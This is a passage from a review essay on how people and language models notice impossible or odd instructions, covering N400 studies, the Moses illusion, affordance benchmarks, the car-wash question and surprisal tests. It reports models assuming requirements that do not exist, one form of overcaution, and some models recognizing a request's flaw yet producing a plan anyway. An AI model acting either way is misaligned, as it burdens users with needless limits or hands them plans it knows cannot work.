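| Ending | Plausibility rating (1–7) | Judged as the researchers intended | Time to judge | Increase in N400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible (psychiatrist) | 6.7 | 92% | 459 ms | – |
| Possible, related (schizophrenic) | 2.3 | 83% | 497 ms | 1.28 |
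| Possible, unrelated (guard) | 1.7 | 91% | 442 ms | 2.45 |
| Impossible, related (pill) | 1.3 | 93% | 394 ms | 3.44 |
| Impossible, unrelated (fence) | 1.0 | 99% | 350 ms | 4.18 |

A separate group supplied the ratings. People found it hardest to judge endings like "schizophrenic", which come closest to making sense. They took longest over these sentences and accepted about one in six as plausible. The N400 rises steadily down the table as the ratings fall. It does not jump between "guard" and "pill", where the endings go from unlikely to impossible, so these results are consistent with a single scale of plausibility with the impossible at the far end.

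In an earlier experiment with the same design, Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012) found that relatedness reduced the N400 for people, such as guards and schizophrenics, but not for things. They inferred that readers first check whether the writer of a prescription, for example, is alive, and consider relatedness only if it is. They also found a larger P600 for the impossible endings. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues did not replicate either pattern. In their data, relatedness reduced the N400 overall, and a Bayesian analysis favoured separate effects of relatedness and animacy over an interaction between them by a factor of 4.5. The reduction for impossible endings alone narrowly missed statistical significance. The P600 was larger for unrelated impossible endings like "fence" than for plausible ones, but not for related impossible endings like "pill".

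Their second experiment is more troubling for anyone interested in instructions. They showed the same sentences to new readers, but instead of asking for plausibility judgments, they occasionally asked about details, such as whether a race took place on a lake. Impossible endings still enlarged the N400. But the N400 no longer differed reliably between a prescription written by a "psychiatrist" and one written by a "guard" or a "schizophrenic", and relatedness had no reliable effect.

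That experiment had only 17 usable participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Metusalem and colleagues did find an effect of relatedness in readers who only answered comprehension questions, but they had nearly twice as many participants and gave them whole scenes instead of single sentences. Still, a person following instructions is normally in the position of the second group, because nobody has told them to rate each request for plausibility before carrying it out.

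### How many animals did Moses take on the Ark?

People also miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch. If a quiz asks how many of each animal Moses took aboard the Ark, most people say "two", although they know that the man with the Ark was Noah. According to The Conversation, 80% of participants in Erickson and Mattson's original 1981 study missed the mistake. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports an error rate of 52.3% across all four questions of this type in that study. The participants had the relevant knowledge, and the experimenters had warned them that some questions would be faulty.

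The illusion is stronger when the wrong name fits the question better. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament men who receive instructions from God. The illusion disappears when Nixon replaces Moses in the question. It also weakens when the wrong name is in a prominent position. Erickson and Mattson found an error rate of 26.5% when they put Moses at the start of a statement and asked people whether it was true or false.

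A common explanation is that people compare a question with what they remember only until the match is good enough. Psychologists who study "good-enough" comprehension think people process language this way much of the time, with a quick, shallow reading that often finishes before a more careful one. This usually works because most questions don't have an incorrect word in place of the correct one.

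Another possibility is that people notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and included "can't say" as an option for every question. The students still gave the Moses-type answer to 49% of the faulty questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions, but also for 11% of the sound ones. This first experiment always listed the options in the same order, which might have encouraged students to pick the first one. In later experiments, the researchers paid people for correct answers and charged them for mistakes, which reduced the illusion only slightly.

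Ignorance explains little of this. In a second experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach, leaving out questions about facts the participants turned out not to know lowered the error rate only from 54% to 52%. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), which reports that figure, used some of the same questions to examine what happens in people who fall for the illusion. Participants first answered under time pressure while also doing a memory-taxing task, and then answered again with as much time as they liked. Some spotted the fault even in their first, hurried answer. Those who missed it were less confident in their answers than people answering sound questions, even under time pressure. They had sensed a problem, but not strongly enough to change their answer. A person who notices this unease about an instruction has a reason to read it again.

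People also catch more faulty questions when faults are common, as Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found. Most everyday instructions are sound, so people are least prepared to notice a fault in one. The same study found that overlooked errors affected what people later remembered.

### Silent repair

Sometimes people do more than overlook a mistake. They replace what the speaker said with something more sensible. In 2013 Edward Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi proposed that this is a rational response to the fact that speakers slip and listeners mishear. A listener who hears an odd sentence should weigh how likely somebody is to mean a thing against how likely that meaning is to come out as the words heard:

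P(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × P(words | meaning)

Read literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle receives the daughter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker is 100,000 times less likely to mean this than to mean that the daughter receives the candle, and that speakers drop the word "to" once in a thousand times. The reading with "to" restored is then 100 times more likely than the literal one. "The ball kicked the girl" is just as absurd, but a speaker who meant "The ball was kicked by the girl" must have dropped two words, "was" and "by". If each omission has a one in a thousand chance, both together have a one in a million chance, and the literal reading is 10 times more likely than the repaired one.

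Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested the theory by asking people questions that showed how they had interpreted each sentence. As predicted, people departed from the literal meaning more often when a small change would make the sentence sensible, and more often when that change restored a missing word than when it deleted an extra one. They also did this more when the surrounding sentences contained other errors, and less when many of those sentences were implausible.

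People seem to repair a flawed question with little effort. In an experiment by Reder and Kusbit, which Speckmann and Unkelbach describe, one group had to answer "can't say" to questions like the one about Moses, and another had to ignore small errors and answer "two". The second task was easier, which suggests that answering the intended question is closer to what people do by default. If people normally noticed the error and then chose to overlook it, the second task should have been harder, because it adds a step.

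This habit often helps a person follow instructions. A cook who hears "heat the soup in a colander" and reaches for a saucepan has probably done what the speaker wanted, without needing to ask. But the habit leads to mistakes when the speaker really meant the odd request. Somebody might say "pour the fresh milk down the sink" because the shop has just recalled it. The request sounds like a slip, since people normally throw away old milk, and a helper who silently corrects it will empty the old carton and leave the contaminated one in the fridge. The same reasoning that fixes a mistaken instruction can wrongly change an unusual one, because both have a low prior probability. The helper can avoid this by checking the correction aloud ("the old milk, you mean?").

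Repair is no help with the sealed jar, because the instruction contains no slip to correct. The listener has to look at the lid.

### Being told to do it

Reading a strange sentence differs from being told to act on it. Experiments that give people an impossible or odd instruction and leave them free to ask, repair, comply or refuse are hard to find. Speckmann and Unkelbach's "can't say" option comes fairly close, since it lets people decline a faulty request, but ticking a box takes no effort and offends nobody. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people actually complied with or refused orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. They understood the orders, however, so the experiments measured their willingness to object rather than their ability to spot a problem.

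Error rates from reading could overstate or understate how often people fail to catch an instruction that doesn't make sense. Acting takes longer than reading and gives people more evidence. Someone who has taken a colander off its hook can see the holes, whereas nothing in a trivia question about the Ark corrects a reader who hasn't noticed that it names Moses instead of Noah. But someone instructed by an employer or a doctor may assume there is a good reason for the instruction and may find it awkward to ask.

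To test this directly, researchers could give people the four soup instructions in a real kitchen, with a safe substitute for the jar and someone available to answer questions. They would record who asked a question, who used a saucepan without asking, and who did as instructed. Until someone runs a test like this, there is no human success rate to compare with a robot's in the same kitchen.

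## What language models know about the uses of objects

Researchers can test a language model's knowledge of objects by asking it thousands of written questions. The earliest tests asked whether a common action suits a common object. Later tests asked models to pick an unusual but workable tool, and some recent ones don't mention the physical fact that the answer depends on. Models have become good at matching objects with uses and at choosing substitutes, but they still make mistakes when nothing in the question draws attention to what the task physically requires.

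### Common uses and unwritten facts

In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested several early models. The best was BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words. Annotators looked at objects in photographs and chose the actions that came to mind for each. The models had to decide whether a given action and object went together. They were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct pairs or accepts wrong ones. After training on 64 kinds of object, BERT scored 0.88 on 16 new kinds. A person who answered a sample of 50 questions scored 0.80. But a rule that ignored the object and accepted any action that had usually been right in training scored 0.82, so a model could do well on the test with little knowledge of particular objects.

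BERT did much worse at linking actions to the properties that make them possible. For example, a person who hears that somebody plugged in a robot can infer that it uses electricity. On such questions, BERT's average F1 across properties was 0.25, compared with 0.67 for the human. The gap nearly disappeared (0.37 compared with 0.40) when the researchers pooled all the answers instead of averaging property by property, so BERT struggled mostly with the less common properties.

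Forbes and colleagues trace the difficulty to what people leave out of their writing. People seldom state what everyone can see, such as that a house they can walk around in must be bigger than they are. Researchers call this reporting bias, and it means that a model that learns from text gets little direct evidence of the most obvious facts. Recipes don't explain that soup would run out of a colander. More recipes might not help, because they would probably leave that out too. A model would have to infer it from things people do write, such as that colanders drain pasta.

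*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) made the matching task harder by putting each object in a sentence. For example, a person can eat an apple on a tree but not an apple logo. Trained annotators judged which of 15 actions a person could perform on each of 2,368 objects in context. Language models of the time, including ChatGPT and Llama 3, scored below 55%, while three people without the training got about 88% of a sample right. These percentages are hard to interpret because the average action applied to only 333 of the objects, so answering "no" every time would agree with the annotators about 86% of the time. The annotators also had trouble with the questions, and some asked whether "throw" should count for kittens, since a person can physically throw one.

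### The shirt and the glasses again

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave language models the 18 scenarios from Glenberg and Robertson's first experiment, in which LSA had failed to separate afforded from nonafforded uses. In one scenario, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his towel (related), his shirt (afforded) or his glasses (nonafforded). Most people have seen someone dry wet feet with a towel, but few have read about anyone using a shirt.

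They tested BERT, a similar model called RoBERTa trained on about ten times as much text, and GPT-3, a far larger model from OpenAI. For BERT they measured the angles between word vectors, as Glenberg and Robertson had done with LSA. For all three they measured surprisal, to see whether the models gave "glasses" a lower probability than "shirt".

Only GPT-3 had reliably higher surprisal for nonafforded objects than for afforded ones, with no reliable difference between afforded and related ones. Some of the BERT and RoBERTa measures showed the reverse pattern, as LSA had. They distinguished the related object ("towel") from the afforded one ("shirt"), but not the afforded one from the nonafforded one ("glasses"). GPT-3's surprisal evidently reflected something other than word association. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) as the other two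 models and much more training text, but the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

Jones and colleagues then asked whether GPT-3's surprisal could account for human judgments, which is a more demanding test. A model is sensitive to affordances if it gives nonafforded objects a higher surprisal on average, even if it assigns a high probability to some senseless sentences and a very low one to some sensible ones. To account for human judgments, its surprisal has to track people's ratings of individual sentences. If it tracked them closely enough, adding information about which objects were afforded would not improve predictions of the ratings based on surprisal.

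The researchers collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw one version of every scenario. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variance in the ratings of the afforded and nonafforded sentences, whereas the afforded/nonafforded label explained 34%. The label remained nearly as useful after the researchers accounted for surprisal, with a statistic for how much it improved the predictions falling only from 45.7 to 36.8.

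However, surprisal may understate what GPT-3 had learned. The students judged whether a sentence made sense, while surprisal measures how likely a particular word was to come next. "Shirt" may be improbable simply because Erik could have used his socks, his sleeve or a picnic blanket. A direct comparison would have required asking the model to judge the sentences too.

Jones and colleagues suggested that bigger models with more data might close the gap, or that people might draw on something these models lack, such as bodily experience or the ability to reason deliberately. They also pointed to a 2012 study by Brendan Johns and Michael Jones, who added people's descriptions of how objects look and feel to a word-statistics model. With those descriptions, the model ranked the related, afforded and nonafforded objects in the same order as people did. This suggests that LSA was missing perceptual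 facts, which a model could get without having a body.

### Choosing a substitute tool

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked children, adults and language models to choose a replacement for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a round-bottomed teapot, which would work; or a stove. Adults chose the object that would work 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text might not be enough for this kind of innovation. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, note that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults.

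Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems of this kind, each with four options, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The task might be to take a hot cake out of the oven without mittens, using a beach towel, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a balloon. The towel protects the hands best, although the lid and the hat are the objects that belong in a kitchen.

In the first experiment, 100 people answered about 86% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower when it had to name an object without explaining its choice. When the researchers told it to evaluate each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%. GPT-3.5 scored much lower with either prompt.

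The second experiment, with 296 people, added two of Anthropic's models and two variations. In one, participants chose among nine objects, including four attractive wrong answers. In the other, they saw pictures of the original four objects instead of their names. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Step by step" marks the prompt with an instruction to evaluate each option first.

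| | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 86.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 81.0 | – | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | – |

The extra options lowered all the scores, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only about as much as people's did and stayed well above the 11% expected from guessing. Replacing names with pictures made little difference to the scores of people or GPT-4o, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 28 points. A model that can choose well from a list of names may therefore not choose well from pictures.

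The written explanations show where the older models went wrong. GPT-3.5 seemed to rule out uses that an object wasn't designed for. Asked to carry water without a glass, it rejected a swimming cap because it "is designed to keep water out". It did not infer from this that an upside-down cap would keep water in. It chose the cap in one answer out of ten, while GPT-4o chose it every time. GPT-3.5 also never chose a wig to sweep a floor, because a wig is not a cleaning tool, while GPT-4o always did.

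GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 both did poorly on one problem, which was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Most people (80%) chose a ruler, whose thin edge can cut through a cucumber, but both models usually chose a vegetable peeler. Their explanation was that a ruler isn't sharp enough, which is true for most foods. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be hard to learn without handling such objects. However, this is only one question, and a fifth of the people also got it wrong.

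Like the experiment with the cube and the cans, the test doesn't show whether a model can recognize when none of the objects would work, because every problem had a workable answer. If someone asks for help with a hot cake and has only a balloon, the model should tell them to wait for the cake to cool.

### From form to use, and which way up

People can usually explain why an object works. Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, looked for signs of the same understanding in these models, using an experiment that psychologists had run on people in 2004. In one story, Jane makes a tool for wiping up spills by tying a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick, and John later presses it against spilled water. Other versions spoil one detail, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. The models judged whether John would have wiped up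 the water, whether the story showed the function of a mop, and whether "mop" was the right word for the object.

According to the theory behind the experiment, an object's physical structure and the user's action directly determine the result. The maker's purpose and the user's goal matter mainly because they influence the structure and the action. Once a listener knows that the object is made of cloth and that John pressed it on the water, Jane's reason for making it should matter little.

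GPT-4's answers followed this pattern. When it used the same seven-point scale as the human participants, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.92 with theirs (1 would mean an identical order). GPT-3 reached 0.67 on the scale and 0.81 when it answered yes or no, but it often gave the wrong factor more weight. People and GPT-4 treated what to call an object as partly separate from whether it had done the job, whereas GPT-3's answers to the two questions rose and fell together. The experiment covered only mops, pencils and whistles, and Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude that GPT-4 arrives at its answers the way people do.

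An object's usefulness can depend on its position. For example, a glass holds water when upright but rolls when on its side. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, in *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning*, gave 16 open-weight models (which anyone can download) 94 multiple-choice questions about what objects can do and 116 about how they are positioned. Two annotators gave identical answers to every question.

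The best model on the first set, Llama 3 70B, got 77% right, where guessing would have gotten 32%. On questions about position, no model got more than 57% right, and guessing would have gotten 48%. The models had trouble saying which way the bottom of a coffee pot faces after somebody turns it upside down. The best model that could use images, LLaVA 1.6 34B, did worst on stacks, such as an upside-down mug on an upside-down bowl with a can on top. It got 10 of the 15 questions about stacks wrong with every picture it was given.

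Reporting bias is a plausible explanation, since people write that chairs are for sitting on but seldom that a chair must be upright first. Photographs seem to have a similar bias, since most show chairs upright. When one model, BLIP, was given a picture of an overturned chair and asked which way its legs pointed, its attention for the words "legs" and "downward" fell on the same part of the picture, even though the legs were in the air. The 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models can do now.

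### Should you walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In the original post, four chat assistants all advised walking. A car wash can't clean a car that is still at home, but the question doesn't include this fact, and the short distance suggests that the issue is whether the trip is long enough to drive.

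Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them, and only five were right on every repeated trial. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes this as nearly every major model failing at something people know by instinct. But when a polling service gave the same choice to 10,000 people, only 71.5% said they would drive. Some of the others may have answered carelessly or imagined that the car was already there, but people clearly don't all find the question trivial.

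One question says little about how a model reasons, and a correct answer can be accidental. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven open-weight models with the distance set anywhere from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance d, they calculated how strongly a model preferred walking:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. They compared these scores with scores for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the models had grasped that the car must be at the car wash, the car-wash score would have been negative at every distance, with no reason to depend on how far away the car wash was. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score, only from a lower starting point:

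s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant negative number. Mentioning the car wash shifted the models toward driving by about the same amount at any distance, and in six of them this was too little to overcome the preference for walking short distances. Those six did not switch to driving until the distance was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its score was just 0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, so a shift of about −2.5 brought it to roughly −1.6, which favours driving.

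A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test without taking the car's location into account. To detect this, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, replaces something too heavy to carry with something one person can carry, which changes the sensible choice. The table shows how often people and some of the ten models chose the more cautious or demanding option, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applied and when it didn't. The last column is the difference, which would be 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a model whose choices didn't depend on the requirement.

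| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Still, the models' errors are the opposite of what the car-wash question would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement that applied, but in 18% of its answers it assumed one that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 did this in 31% of its answers, and a household assistant that did the same would warn the camper against using the tin can.

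Models still miss requirements of the car-wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. Li and colleagues put a broader set of questions to 14 models, which averaged 61.5% accuracy on this type. They averaged between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other kinds of hidden requirement, including cases where the available means cannot do the job. The set had no tightly matched pairs, so some of the correct answers may reflect caution.

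Better prompts can help, but not dependably. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with no further instructions, and it never gave the correct answer, which is to drive. When Jo told it to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Telling it where the car was parked, along with other details about the user, raised its score only to 30%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same method, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. But when the method was placed inside longer prompts like those companies use in their products, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one prompt and 6 out of 20 with another. Li and colleagues tried three prompts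 on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations made a model better at telling when a requirement applied.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, with numbers added to make them look like calculation problems. Some involve a tool that lacks a necessary property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not supply a plan that ignored it. GPT-5.5 passed 52.8% of the items about unsuitable tools, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 30.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered another 45.1% without objecting, and in 22.6% it recognized the problem but went along with the request anyway.

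These scores are hard to compare with the much better results from Li and colleagues because the two sets of questions had different purposes. Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote their requests to hide the flaw and kept the versions that a strong model got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Every request was also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

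Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it. When they removed the misleading details and asked about the underlying fact, the models usually answered correctly. But this check covered cases in which a model had already noticed the flaw and complied anyway, so the models were likely to have the knowledge. It doesn't establish that they also had it when they raised no objection. Spotting a flaw and still producing a plan is a problem in itself, because a robot might carry out the plan. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of all requests.

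### Can text alone teach affordances?

Language models have largely stopped making some of the older mistakes. GPT-3 could already separate the shirt from the glasses, and by 2024 the best models chose wigs and swimming caps about as reliably as people did. Models released in the first half of 2026 still missed some unstated requirements and added others that didn't exist, especially when a question suggested a calculation or a convenient shortcut, though newer models may do better.

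GPT-3 provides the clearest evidence against a strict version of Glenberg and Robertson's objection to learning from words alone. It was trained only on text, yet its surprisal reflected affordances that LSA had missed. GPT-4o's success with substitute tools is weaker evidence because it was also trained on images. But DeepSeek R1, which handles only text, came close to the human raters on the paired questions. In Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy's test, the text-only Llama 3 70B scored 77% on what objects can do, compared with 69% for the best model that could process images.

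Language models learn about objects indirectly from bodily experience, because people with hands and eyes wrote the text they are trained on and described what was heavy, sharp, absorbent or likely to spill. A model can combine those descriptions to reach a conclusion nobody wrote down, such as that a wig would sweep up dust. People may reason differently. When Gjerde and colleagues asked their first group of participants how they had solved the problems, 65% said they had visualized the objects, and 23% said they had reasoned about the objects' properties.

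At a 2022 workshop described in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that patients given paralysing drugs can still think although they cannot act. Another participant noted that people with locked-in syndrome, who can hardly move, have written books by blinking, but that they had developed their abilities through earlier contact with the world. A body may therefore be important for learning about objects without being necessary for using that knowledge. A language model has never had a body, so whatever it knows about objects comes from people's experience.

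It is harder to dismiss the weaker objection that text may teach many affordances but leave gaps where people seldom describe what they see or feel. The ruler, the cucumber and the questions about upside-down mugs all fit this account. But if lack of sight were the whole problem, pictures should have fixed it. The best model with images scored 55% on the questions about position, slightly below the 57% of the best text-only model. Pictures of mugs in their usual position may be no more informative than sentences about them.

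The car wash example gives little support to this objection. The same model that recommends walking can explain that the car has to be there if a prompt makes it consider the task first. The model had learned this fact from text but didn't use it when it recommended walking.

Written tests also leave out much of what people learn by handling things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the beach towel for the hot cake every time and nearly always suggested folding it, but the test did not cover how thick the folded towel had to be to prevent a burn, or whether someone could still grip the tin through it.

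## Whether models separate impossible events from unusual ones

A wrong answer, such as advice to walk to the car wash, is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Researchers can test for that knowledge without asking questions, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences or by examining its internal activity as it processes them. These methods have led to opposite conclusions about whether models distinguish impossible events from unusual ones, even when applied to the same models and sentences.

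### The paired-sentence test

In a paired-sentence test, a model gets two nearly identical sentences, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. The model is right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Because surprisal is a logarithm, the surprisals simply add up:

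surprisal(sentence) = surprisal(word 1) + surprisal(word 2 | word 1) + …

If two sentences differ only at the end, the shared beginning adds the same amount to both, and the ending decides the result.

Michaelov and colleagues use the pair "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence with "brake". An explorer could conceivably hand out a parking ticket, but a brake couldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "explorer" a probability of 1/65,536 at that point and "brake" a probability of 1/8,192. Then

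- surprisal(explorer) = −log₂(1/65,536) = 16 bits
- surprisal(brake) = −log₂(1/8,192) = 13 bits

The model assigns the impossible ending, "brake", eight times the probability of the unusual one, so it gets the pair wrong. The same model would have gotten the pair right if the impossible ending had been "stamp", which has a surprisal of 17 bits, even with no more information about who issues parking tickets.

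The probability of the full stop also counts. "By the brake" could be the start of "by the brake inspector", and a model that gave this continuation a high probability would give a low one to a full stop straight after "brake". Random guessing would get about half the pairs right. Researchers often use the test on base models, which have been trained only to predict text, with no further training in answering questions or following instructions.

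### The laptop that bought the teacher

Early results were promising. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five base models with up to 30 billion parameters. In its main set, each pair of sentences uses the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Latent semantic analysis (LSA) ignores word order, so it would give both sentences the same vector. The language models gave the possible version the higher probability in 93% to 98% of the pairs.

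The models did less well when the reversed event was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". They were right 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people's average ratings. People scored 100% on the impossible events, but the researchers had excluded anyone whose ratings did not separate those sentences by at least a point on a seven-point scale. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. People write about unusual events disproportionately often because they are interesting, while impossible events hardly appear in text at all.

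Other results from the same study show that a sentence's probability depends on much more than its plausibility. When the researchers swapped the person and the object in a sentence, people's ratings of the two versions tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.29). The models' scores for the two versions had correlations between 0.57 and 0.95, so a sentence made of predictable words got a fairly high score in either order. The models were also less consistent than people when words were replaced with synonyms. For pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", people's ratings had a correlation of 0.90, while the models' scores had correlations between 0.27 and 0.56. Kauf and colleagues conclude that raw probability can't serve as a direct measure of plausibility. Their test works as well as it does because it compares two sentences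 containing the same words, so most of these other influences cancel out.

Michaelov and colleagues point to a different weakness. In every pair, the possible event was also the typical one, so a model could succeed by favouring familiar events even if it could not tell an odd event from an impossible one. Such a model would prefer soup in a saucepan to soup in a colander, but that preference would not show how it judges soup in the tin can.

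### When the impossible word belongs to the scene

To separate these influences, Michaelov and colleagues used the English sentences from Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' brain-recording experiment, whose endings vary in whether they are possible, typical and related to the rest of the sentence. They added a smaller set in Mandarin. They tested base models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with up to 14 billion parameters. (They give the number of models as 35 but list English scores for 40.)

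The table shows the results for each type of pair, with example endings for the sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …". The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 40 models.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (unrelated) | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (related) | 86–98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% |
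| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the last type of pair, which includes the explorer and the brake. The Mandarin scores ranged from 22% to 50%. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so a score of 17% means that something was pushing the model towards the wrong answer. This may be word association, since "medication" is more closely related to cures and diseases than "guest" is. In the brain recordings, by contrast, readers judging plausibility had a larger N400 for impossible, related endings than for possible, unrelated ones.

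Bigger models were no better at this. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored 17%, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the previous generation scored 41%. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of ten models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. The largest model's score on the doctor/medication pairs rose from 43% before training to 92% afterwards, but its score on the guest/medication pairs fell from 46% to 29%. While learning to predict text, the model evidently also learned which words go together, and this lowered its score on the guest/medication pairs.

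Models also give common words higher probabilities than rare ones, and word frequency strongly affected which pairs they got right. Relatedness and typicality still mattered after controlling for frequency. A bigger limitation is that all the models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by 2026 standards, so the lack of improvement up to 14 billion parameters doesn't establish that much larger models would fail too.

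### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

A brake can't issue a parking ticket because it isn't alive, which has little to do with affordances. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) came closer to testing affordances, using 70 short descriptions of actions, each with four possible endings. In one, a person smashes a pumpkin using a hammer, a boulder, a leaf or a number. The researchers asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into categories and another 50 to rate how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages for each category.

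| Category | Example: chilling a drink using … | Responses that matched the category | Likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

"Inconceivable" events make no sense even in an imaginary world, and participants saw this category labeled "nonsense". Participants mostly told inconceivable events apart from impossible ones but rated both as almost equally unlikely, so they must have sorted them by something other than likelihood.

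Hu and colleagues then measured surprisal in five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In each model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable events. A program that predicted words by counting sequences in an enormous collection of text did not reliably separate these four categories, so the models had learned more than which phrases people have written before. Their surprisal also predicted people's likelihood ratings. However, it varied widely among the impossible and inconceivable events, nearly all of which people had rated close to zero. This would make it hard to choose a surprisal threshold above which a robot should reject an instruction.

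These results are more encouraging than those for the explorer and the brake, but Hu and colleagues did not separate possibility from relatedness. Snow is cold, unlike fire, and detergent, an improbable thing to wash hair with, is associated with washing, unlike the impossible alternative, a rainbow. A model that relied on word association would therefore also get the order right in at least some of their examples. The improbable events weren't always very improbable either. One was baking a cake in an air fryer, and events in this category were judged probable in 36% of responses. Jones and colleagues did match their sentences for relatedness, but they reported GPT-3's averages and not how many individual pairs it got right.

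Surprisal also rises for reasons unrelated to events. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared sentences about a glass of "cold water" with versions that used "cold tears", "cold laptops" and the ungrammatical "water cold". In all eight models tested, sentences like the "cold laptops" one were the most surprising on average. Ungrammatical sentences were no more surprising than those like the "cold tears" one, and the scores for these three kinds overlapped a great deal.

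### Finding a direction inside the model

Next-word probabilities have to reflect everything that affects what people write, but a model could represent possibility separately in its internal activity. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such a representation.

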